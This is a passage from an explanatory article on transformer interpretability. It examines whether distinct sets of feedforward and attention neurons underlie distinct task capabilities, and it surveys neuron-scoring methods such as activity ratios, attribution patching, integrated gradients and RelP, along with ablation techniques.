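# Whether feedforward and attention neurons form the basis of distinct task capabilities in transformers

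## What are feedforward and attention neurons, and what does the hypothesis claim?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The same trained network can write code, add two numbers and make a verb agree with its subject. Engineers don't assign parts of the network to these tasks, but the hypothesis is that training makes different tasks depend on different sets of neurons, the network's smallest working parts. Coding would depend on one set, for example, and arithmetic on another.

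Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, deleted neurons from several models to remove their ability to code. They concluded with a cautious version of the hypothesis, that some neurons matter more than others for a specific task, and found this for both feedforward and attention neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make the much stronger claim that language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning each draw on a largely distinct set of feedforward neurons, much as they draw on distinct networks in the human brain.

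### Inside one transformer block

Every token position carries a vector that runs through the whole network, the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer, or block, contains an attention part and a feedforward part (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

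$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the vector the token starts with, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention in block $i$, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the feedforward part, which takes its input after attention has added its own. Nothing overwrites the stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them actively deletes it. After the last block a final matrix turns the vector into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

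Attention moves information between positions. Take the text "The keys to the cabinet". To continue with "are" rather than "is", the network needs, at the position of "cabinet", the information that the subject three words back is plural. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into three steps:

$$v_j = W_V x_j \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j \qquad o_i = W_O z_i$$

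The head multiplies the stream at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a short value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. At position $i$, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors from that position and the earlier ones. The weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one, and the head computes them by matching a "query" vector at $i$ against a "key" vector at each $j$. The matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the stream. If the head puts most of its weight at "cabinet" on the earlier word "keys", it adds mostly information about "keys" to the stream at "cabinet".

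An attention neuron is one coordinate of these short vectors. It is called a value neuron if it belongs to $v_j$, before the mixing, and a pre-out neuron if it belongs to $z_i$, after the mixing and before $W_O$. The terms come from Pochinkov and Schoots, who got similar results from deleting either type.

The feedforward part works on each position separately. In its plain form it computes

$$f(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

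The first matrix widens the vector, classically to four times the width of the stream. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each coordinate by itself; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A feedforward neuron is one coordinate of the widened vector after $\sigma$, so neuron $k$ has the activation $h_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$, where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W_{in}$. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use an expansion that makes the neuron's role easier to see. Leaving out the last bias,

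$$f(x) = \sum_k h_k\, u_k$$

with $u_k$ the $k$-th column of $W_{out}$. Each neuron thus has a pattern it responds to, $w_k$, and a fixed vector it contributes, $u_k$. The input only settles how much of that vector goes into the stream.

Most recent models use a gated form, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed and which, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted. Here

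$$h_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(w_k \cdot x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $g_k$ is a second input pattern, the gate. The neuron is still one coordinate, read before the output matrix. But the second factor can take either sign, so a gated neuron can subtract its vector from the stream as well as add it, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

### How many there are, and what else goes by the name

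Multiplying out the layer sizes that Yu and Ananiadou list for two older models, and those that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives for two newer ones, yields these totals:

| Model | Layers | Feedforward neurons | Value neurons | Pre-out neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 36 | 184,320 | 46,080 | 46,080 |
| Llama-7B | 32 | 352,256 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 458,752 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
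| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 6,709,248 | 129,024 | 2,064,384 |

Value neurons are less common in the newer models because several heads there share one set of value vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting one value neuron affects four heads, while deleting a pre-out neuron affects only one.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the feedforward neurons. The model splits each feedforward part into many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts with 768 neurons each, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). That makes 4.7 million feedforward neurons, and each token passes through about 295,000 of them.

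Not everyone would call all of these units neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for coordinates in a "privileged basis", where something in the architecture makes those particular axes special. Feedforward neurons qualify because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since rotating its axes and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would give exactly the same model. Inside an attention head, no function acts on single coordinates of the value vector, so by this standard an attention neuron may be an arbitrary slice of the head.

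Papers also define these neurons differently. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) defines an attention neuron as a row or column of the query, key or value matrix. Yu and Ananiadou use "value neuron" for any neuron, feedforward or attention, that directly raises the probability of the answer, and "query neuron" for one that helps to activate a value neuron. Two papers that report on "value neurons" may therefore have measured different things.

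### Ablation and circuits

The basic experiment on a neuron is ablation, which means replacing its activation with another number and measuring how the model's performance changes. The simplest replacement is zero. Other common choices are the neuron's average over many texts and its value on a slightly altered input. With an altered input, the neuron might behave as it would on "86 + 16 =" while the model works on "86 + 15 =". Zeros and averages can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may reflect that unusual state more than the loss of the neuron. Altered-input values avoid this problem, but they give the model misleading information, whereas zeros and averages only remove information. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the results. When Han and colleagues ablated the most important neurons for formal reasoning tasks in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy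 on tasks in that domain fell by 32.9 points with altered-input values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros.

A circuit is a set of parts that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, with or without the connections between them. The parts can be components (whole attention heads and whole feedforward blocks) or single neurons. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 such components and between 229,376 and 350,208 feedforward neurons.

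### Tasks, domains and capabilities

A task is a set of inputs with correct answers, such as two-digit addition problems. A domain is a family of tasks. Han and colleagues sort 46 tasks into four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (which includes arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. They based these domains on neuroscience, but they concede that for many of the tasks no one has checked which brain network people use.

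A capability is harder to pin down, because nobody observes it directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Failing a test therefore does not prove that the capability is missing, and a success may depend partly on other abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with this problem in mind. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems used to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning" and scored by exact match. To score a point, a model must reason, but it must also read English, follow the instruction and write the answer in the right form. A search for the neurons that matter on GSM8K will find neurons for all of these.

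The converse problem arises when the comparison dataset contains the skill under study. Pochinkov and Schoots compared code with the Pile, a large general text collection that is about 10% code. They filtered out the text labelled as coming from GitHub and expected that more thorough cleaning would have separated the two abilities slightly better.

The format of a dataset affects which neurons are found with it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six mixture-of-experts models by the size of their contribution on different kinds of text. Two samples of the same content in the same format shared 61% to 67% of their top neurons on average, but the overlap fell to 35% when one sample was multiple choice and the other free generation. A set of "medical neurons" found with multiple-choice questions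 therefore reflects the question format to a fair extent.

### The hypothesis in four grades

"Task capabilities rest on distinct neurons" can mean any of the following:

1. Relative importance: some neurons matter more for one task than for others.
2. Necessity: a small set of neurons is necessary for a task.
3. Exclusive use: a set is necessary for a task, sufficient for it, and serves no other task.
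4. Division: the whole model divides into such sets, one for each capability.

The relative-importance claim predicts that the top-ranked neurons for two tasks will differ more than those for two samples of one task. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern for domains. When they selected the top 6.25% of neurons, samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of them, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The claim is modest, since a network in which every neuron mattered equally for everything would be very odd. A ranking by activity also need not reflect what the model depends on. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites Le and Li (2026), who intervened on neurons in multilingual models that responded mainly to one language and found that these neurons scored near zero on a measure of language-specific effect.

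If a set is necessary for a task, ablating it should hurt that task much more than ablating a random set of the same size and kind. This claim doesn't cover other tasks, so the claims in the list are not strictly ordered by strength. A set can be necessary for arithmetic because it is necessary for everything. Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and feedforward blocks lowered accuracy on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Relative importance can also hold without necessity, because a backup part of a model often takes over when one part is gone. Partly for this reason, Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons in small steps and recalculated importance each time.

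Exclusive use predicts that ablating the set will make the task fail and leave every other task intact, and that the task will still work when everything except the set is ablated. Taken literally, this is close to impossible for any task posed in English, because both the task and its neighbours need the parts that process English. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a circuit that suffices for a task has to run from the input to the output, so it will include low-level processing that other tasks share, even if distinct modules take over afterwards. Brain-imaging studies avoid this problem by subtracting the activity of a control condition. Since a set that suffices for a task will usually include shared machinery, a testable version of this grade has to specify which shared machinery it sets aside.

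Division predicts that every pair of capabilities has low overlap and that most of the network belongs to one capability or another. If each task had its own 0.1% of the neurons, at most a thousand tasks would fit, so the sets would have to belong to domains or broad skills. Han and colleagues come nearest to asserting division, but even they found only a difference of degree. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks within a domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, while two random sets of that size would overlap by less than 0.1%.

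### Three rival pictures

One alternative is that tasks rely mostly on shared, general components. Li and Subramani found 17 components common to the circuits of all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, and 14 of these were whole feedforward blocks. On this view, tasks differ in how they use the shared components. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) give an example in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Their prompts state several facts about which points in a small graph are connected, and an instruction says which fact to report. By editing an early activation without changing the written instruction, they switched which fact two models reported, and the same attention heads then responded to different facts. If this view is right, ablating the neurons that matter most for one task should damage most tasks. The view could also be partly right. *Neuron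 Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found neurons that were influential in all seven tasks it tested and, after setting those aside, others that were specific to single tasks.

In a distributed code, by contrast, the model stores a piece of knowledge or a skill as a pattern across many neurons, none of them important alone. The idea is older than transformers. Arora and colleagues credit Smolensky (1986) with the point that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its neurons. If a model uses a distributed code, small ablations should do little, damage should grow gradually with the number of neurons removed, and no small set of neurons should suffice.

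Alternatively, single neurons may matter a good deal but each serve several tasks. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from this view, borrowed from neuroscience, that one neuron can take part in several functional networks at once. If so, ablating a task's key neurons would sharply hurt that task and also harm a few others, in combinations we couldn't predict from any list of domains.

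### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Elhage, Hume and colleagues judged in 2022 that neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. A polysemantic neuron could rank high for both a coding task and an unrelated geography task, and deleting it to remove one ability would also partly impair the other.

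Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength on each neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees) and at −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and the positive ones do little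 harm as long as neighbours are rarely active together. Any axis through the centre of the pentagon picks up at least four of the five features, so if the two axes are neurons, both are polysemantic.

In superposition, each feature spreads over many neurons, so coding and geography could use entirely different features and still share neurons. Overlap between two tasks' neurons would then be weak evidence that the tasks share any computation. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons don't necessarily indicate superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which a network's random starting weights are enough to make some neurons polysemantic, even when there are more neurons than features.

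## How are the neurons that matter for a task found?

To tell whether two tasks use the same neurons, researchers must first decide which neurons each task uses, and there is no standard way to do this. Some rank neurons by how active they are on the task's data, some by how well their activation predicts the right answer, and some by how much the output would change if the activation changed. A neuron can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

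### How active a neuron is

The cheapest methods run text through the model and record each neuron's activation. Pochinkov and Schoots tried four ways of summarising the activations $h_k(d)$ of neuron $k$ over a dataset $D$:

$$I_{freq} = \frac{\#\{d : h_k(d) > 0\}}{|D|} \qquad I_{abs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_d |h_k(d)|$$

$$I_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_d h_k(d)^2} \qquad I_{std} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_d \left(h_k(d) - \bar h_k\right)^2}$$

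These are the frequency of positive activation, the mean absolute value, the root mean square and the standard deviation ($\bar h_k$ is the neuron's average). The rationale is that most neurons stay near zero on most inputs, so a departure from zero probably carries information. For example, a neuron with activations 0, 0, 0, 4 on four tokens and another with 1, 1, 1, 1 both have a mean absolute value of 1. Frequency is higher for the steady neuron (1 against 0.25), while the root mean square (2 against 1) and the standard deviation (1.7 against 0) are higher for the one that fires rarely but strongly.

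None of these separates a coding neuron from a neuron that is busy on everything. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore divide a neuron's importance on the data they want the model to forget by its importance on the data they want it to retain:

$$\mathrm{Score}(k) = \frac{I(D_{forget}, k)}{I(D_{retain}, k) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ratio also removes an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a feedforward neuron's activation and halving its output vector $u_k$ doesn't change the model's output, but it doubles the neuron's mean absolute activation. The doubling cancels in the ratio as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible.

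Pochinkov and Schoots don't use frequency to score attention neurons, because nothing sets those neurons' negative values to zero. Flipping the signs of a value neuron and the matching column of $W_O$ can therefore change the neuron's frequency score without changing what the model computes. The same is true of the gated feedforward neurons in Llama and Qwen models (flip the signs of $w_k$ and $u_k$), so frequency is a poor choice for those too.

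All these scores are easy to compute because they need only forward passes and two sets of text, with no labelled answers. Pochinkov and Schoots ran their experiments on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. But the scores require a dataset that captures the capability, which is easier to find for Python than for manipulation. The ratio can also give high scores to neurons that barely activate. For example, a neuron with a mean activation of 0.02 on code and 0.001 on other text scores near 20 if $\epsilon$ is tiny. A more basic weakness is that the formulas don't account for what the neuron adds to the residual stream or whether later layers use it.

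### Whether a neuron predicts the answer

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activation gives away the label in a classification task, such as whether a review is positive. Their model was RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in masked words. For each task they first trained a soft prompt, a series of extra vectors that go in front of the text, while leaving the model's own weights alone. They then read each neuron's activation at the positions of those vectors. (This works because RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions. In a GPT-style model, a prompt at the start can't receive anything from the text after it, so its activations would be the same for every input.)

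A neuron's baseline at prompt position $p$ is its average activation there over the training set. If its activation on a new text is above the baseline, that counts as a guess of "positive", and otherwise as "negative". The accuracy of these guesses on held-out examples, $\mathrm{Acc}(k, p)$, gives the neuron's predictivity:

$$\mathrm{Pred}(k) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \max_{p \in P_i} \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(k,p),\; 1 - \mathrm{Acc}(k,p)\big)$$

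The inner maximum is included because a neuron whose activation predicts the wrong label 90% of the time is as informative as one that predicts the right label 90% of the time. The outer maximum takes the best position in each prompt. The score is then averaged over five separately trained prompts, $P_1$ to $P_5$, so a neuron has to be predictive in all of them to score highly. Wang and colleagues split tasks with more than two labels into several two-way tasks. To get 100 skill neurons for a task with the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, they take 50 that separate entailment from contradiction and 50 that separate neutral from the other two.

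The method requires labelled data and five rounds of prompt training per task. It suits tasks with a handful of possible answers and has no obvious extension to writing an essay or a program. Predictivity scores also start high, since they can't fall below 50% and choosing the best position raises them further. And a predictive neuron may play no part in producing the answer. Once some part of the network has detected that a review is positive, many later neurons may vary with that result even if the output doesn't depend on them. Wang and colleagues therefore added noise to the neurons in a separate experiment to test whether the task depended on them.

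### How sensitive the model is to a neuron's weights

A gradient measures how much one number changes when another changes slightly, and one backward pass through a network computes the gradients for all its weights and activations. In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) built a score from weight gradients. They called it causal gradient variation with special tokens and used it on Llama-2-7B-chat with prompts that contained five worked examples.

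They began by finding out which tokens matter. They added random noise to the gate values of the feedforward neurons, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the correct label fell. Noise did the most damage at the special tokens, the markers that separate instructions, questions and answers in a chat prompt. Song and colleagues concluded that the model gathers its representation of the task there. So they compute the loss only for the set $S$ of special tokens and differentiate it with respect to the gate weights:

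$$L_i = -\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \qquad \delta = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W_{gate}}$$

The method reduces $\delta$ to one score per neuron and keeps the top 5%, or 17,613 neurons. Scoring takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt. The paper compares this score with three others: the same gradient taken over all tokens, how much parameters change during training on the task, and an existing entropy score for finding language-specific neurons.

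This score has an odd property. With the gated neuron defined earlier, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k}\,(w_k \cdot x)\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(g_k \cdot x)\; x$$

If $g_k \cdot x = 0$, the neuron's activation is zero and it contributes nothing, but the gradient can still be large because the slope of SiLU at zero is one half. The score thus finds neurons through which a small change of weights would alter the loss, whether or not they contribute to the current output. The loss is also for predicting the markers rather than the answer. Song and colleagues define task-specific neurons as having a large effect on one task and little effect on others, but their score has no term for the other tasks. They had to check the effect on other tasks afterwards, by inhibiting the neurons.

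### Attribution patching, step by step

A more direct approach is to ask what would happen to the answer if one activation were different. Take a pair of inputs that differ in one relevant respect, an original $x$ and an altered version $x'$, and a metric $m$ that measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. Activation patching is the altered-input ablation described earlier, applied to one neuron, and its result is the drop in $m$:

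$$\Delta_k = m(x) - m\big(x \mid h_k \leftarrow h_k(x')\big)$$

This is the best of these measurements, but it needs the most computation because it requires a separate forward pass for each neuron at each token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 2.7 billion passes.

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation, replaces the ablation with a straight-line estimate:

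$$\hat\Delta_k = \big(h_k(x) - h_k(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_k}$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to the connections between components, and Han and colleagues applied it to feedforward neurons. Here is how it goes for one of their examples, subject-verb agreement:

1. Write a minimal pair. The original is "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and the altered version is "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Both must have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.
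2. Choose the metric, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
3. Run the model on both inputs and store every neuron's activation at the last token. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one neuron has the activation 1.5 on the original and 0.2 on the altered version.
4. Run one backward pass from the metric, which gives the gradient for every neuron at once. Suppose this neuron's gradient is 0.4.
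5. Multiply: (1.5 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.52. Giving the neuron its "key" value should lower the model's preference for "are" by about 0.52.

Han and colleagues add up these scores over all the pairs in a task and keep the highest 0.1%. They count only positive scores, because neurons with positive scores support the correct answer. This leaves 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

A neuron scores high only if both factors are large. Many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" but have a gradient near zero because they don't influence the verb, while others may influence the verb strongly but have the same activation on both inputs. Scoring the whole network takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation 30,000-fold for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, and the same arithmetic gives a reduction of over seven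 million-fold for its feedforward neurons.

The choice of prompt pair affects which neurons the method can find. For example, agreement might depend on a neuron that detects that a verb should come next, but that neuron scores zero if it is equally active after "key" and "keys". Similarly, Nanda notes that when a model has to name the person who receives something, comparing two prompts that differ only in the recipient reveals nothing about how the model recognises the task. Minimal pairs therefore miss much of the processing that both prompts share. Han and colleagues also read activations only at the last token, so a neuron's activity at the earlier word "keys" does not count towards its score, even if it registers the plural there.

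When no natural pairs exist, Arora and colleagues set $h_k(x')$ to zero, so the score becomes the activation times its gradient. The score then no longer filters out neurons that would be active on both members of a pair, including general-purpose ones.

### Where the straight line fails

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but patching can make a large one. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways that gradient-based scores miss important neurons or heads. One is saturation. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an activation from 0 to 1 and is flat above 1. If the activation is 2 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is also zero.

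The other is cancellation. A neuron can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total is 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. To address this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. This requires one extra backward pass per layer.

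The approximation suits feedforward neurons fairly well. Kramár and colleagues read them after the nonlinearity because that makes the metric closer to linear in the activation. Most of the saturation problems they saw in attention came from queries and keys, which, unlike value and pre-out neurons, pass through the softmax that sets the attention weights. Nanda also reports that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of a head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

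Attribution patching's linear estimate can still be wrong because later layers are nonlinear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to these layers and found that it had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature at the patched component. For a single neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, the leading error has size $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\,|\partial^2 m/\partial h_k^2|$. They divide this by the size of the score to get a reliability measure. The score is trustworthy when this measure is near zero, but even its sign may be wrong when the measure is near one. They suggest correcting only the components whose scores are unreliable by this measure, and a version of the correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

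A simpler safeguard is to run real activation patching on the top candidates. This removes neurons that scored too high but doesn't recover those that scored too low. Nanda therefore presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, with stricter methods to confirm them.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by taking the gradient at many points between the two activations. In Arora and colleagues' version,

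$$\hat\Delta_k^{IG} = \big(h_k(x) - h_k(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(x \mid h_k \leftarrow h_k^{\alpha})}{\partial h_k}\, d\alpha$$

where $h_k^{\alpha}$ moves from $h_k(x')$ at $\alpha = 0$ to $h_k(x)$ at $\alpha = 1$. In the saturation example the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. In fact, for one neuron at a time the integral equals the activation-patching effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But then every neuron needs several passes of its own, which defeats the purpose. To score many neurons in a few passes, one has to move them together, and their scores then pick up each other's effects. Arora and colleagues approximate the integral with 10 backward passes. Li and Subramani use five points and move the input embeddings from one prompt to the other instead of moving the activations. At 8 billion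 parameters and above, Zhang and Wang put the cost of integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task.

Relevance patching, or RelP, goes back to a single backward pass but changes the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, treat the awkward parts of the network as constants during that pass:

- In each normalisation step, they freeze the number that the vector is divided by.
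- In attention, they freeze the weights $A_{ij}$.
- SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and they freeze the factor.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies two quantities, they halve the gradient. For a product $ab$, activation times gradient gives $ab$ for each of the two inputs, or $2ab$ in total, and halving restores the right sum.

The score is then

$$\hat\Delta_k^{RelP} = \big(h_k(x) - h_k(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{lin}}{\partial h_k}$$

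with $m_{lin}$ the same metric computed through this partly frozen model, whose forward pass gives the same output as before. On 100 pairs of sentences in which GPT-2 Large had to name the recipient of an object, scores for feedforward outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with real activation patching under RelP and 0.006 under plain attribution patching. That is a dramatic gap, but it concerns the summed outputs of feedforward blocks, which are much larger changes than a single neuron makes. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to single neurons.

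Freezing the attention weights also has a drawback. RelP gives a score of zero to any neuron that works only by changing which word a later head attends to, because the neuron's whole effect runs through those weights. This may be why Li and Subramani found only weak agreement between RelP and integrated gradients.

### Two neurons, two answers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we want to find the neurons behind coding. Our minimal pair is two versions of a short program. The original returns "win" if a score is at least 3, and the altered version reverses the comparison, so the answer becomes "lose".

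| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation on code | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean absolute activation on general text | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Ratio score** | **4** | **1** |
| Activation on the original program | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Activation on the altered program | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of the logit difference | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Attribution score** | **0** | **0.8** |

The ratio selects neuron A and attribution selects neuron B. Neuron A might respond to brackets and indentation. It is a "code neuron" in the sense that it is four times as active on code, but its gradient-based score of zero suggests that this answer doesn't depend on it. The zero could instead result from saturation, and one real patch would settle whether it does. Neuron A could also matter for other parts of coding, such as closing a bracket. Neuron B might compare quantities. The answer depends on it, but it is just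 as active on ordinary text and may well help with questions about prices or ages too.

A study that selects neurons as in A can easily support the relative-importance claim if "importance" means activity. Low overlap between the selected sets is not further evidence. With $\epsilon$ negligible, a neuron's score for code against text is one divided by its score for text against code, so each ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The top neurons for code and for text will therefore be different sets in any model, even one with no meaningful specialisation. Only ablation can show whether the neurons in such a set contribute to the task.

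Attribution scores neurons separately for each task, so the method does not force the top neurons for two tasks to differ, and low overlap between them is a real finding about the model. But this finding covers only the neurons that carry the contrast in each minimal pair. Two tasks could depend on hundreds of the same neurons and still show no overlap if those neurons were equally active on both members of every pair.

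## What would show that a set of neurons carries a task?

A high score only makes a neuron a candidate. To test whether a task depends on the candidates, researchers ablate the whole set and measure what the model can still do. The result depends on which values replace the neurons' activations and which other ablation is used for comparison. A poor choice of either can make ordinary neurons look like task neurons.

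### What to put in a neuron's place

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of an attention head into an average and a deviation from it, and the same split works for a neuron:

$$h_k(x) = \mu_k + \delta_k(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only $\delta_k(x)$, the part that varies between inputs. Resample ablation replaces this deviation with the one from another input, either chosen at random or matched to the original, as in the altered-input ablation described earlier. If a neuron stays near 2.5 on every input, zeroing it removes a constant that carries no information about the input but that later layers may depend on. Mean-ablating it changes almost nothing.

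Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does by itself, either because the model now treats the input as a different one or because the value conflicts with everything else in the network and produces a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures importance. To separate the two, they search for the constant that does the least damage,

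$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid h_k \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model departs from it. No constant carries information about $x$, so all constants delete equally, and whatever damage zero does beyond $a^*$ must be spoofing. Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small with prompts that require the name of the person who receives an object. For the median head or feedforward block, the damage under the best constant was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. So nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing had nothing to do with the information lost. The share may well be smaller for a single neuron, which contributes much less to the stream than a whole block does.

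The mean can also be an unnatural value. If a neuron's activations cluster around −2 and +2, their mean is 0, which the neuron may never take. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, therefore propose peak ablation, or peak-activation centring: sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and set the neuron to the centre of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a default value, which it departs from when it detects something, and that the default adds the least noise. They ablated randomly chosen pre-out neurons in four models, so the best replacement was simply the one that did the least harm. With half of these neurons ablated in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token was as follows:

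| Replacement | Value given to the neuron | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | its own activation | 60.1% |
| Peak | its most common activation | 51.3% |
| Mean | its average activation | 49.7% |
| Zero | 0 | 48.0% |
| Resample | its activation on random or machine-generated text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

Zero ablation does nearly as well as peak ablation because most attention neurons' activations centre on zero. Peak ablation isn't always better, though. With 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, zeroing left 11.2% accuracy and peak ablation left 6.4%. Resampling did poorly with values taken from unrelated text, which isn't evidence against using values from a matched prompt.

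How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compares the accuracy lost when the same units are ablated each way. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models whose average activations are almost exactly zero, but only 0.54 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and found much the same pattern of damage, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for neurons under their two attribution methods. Zeroing is riskier when the set includes outlier neurons, whose activations are many times larger than those of their neighbours.

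### Necessity, faithfulness and completeness

Ablating enough neurons of any kind will hurt a model. Li and Subramani therefore subtract the damage done by a random set $R$, which has the same size and the same mix of component types as the task's set $S$ and doesn't overlap with it:

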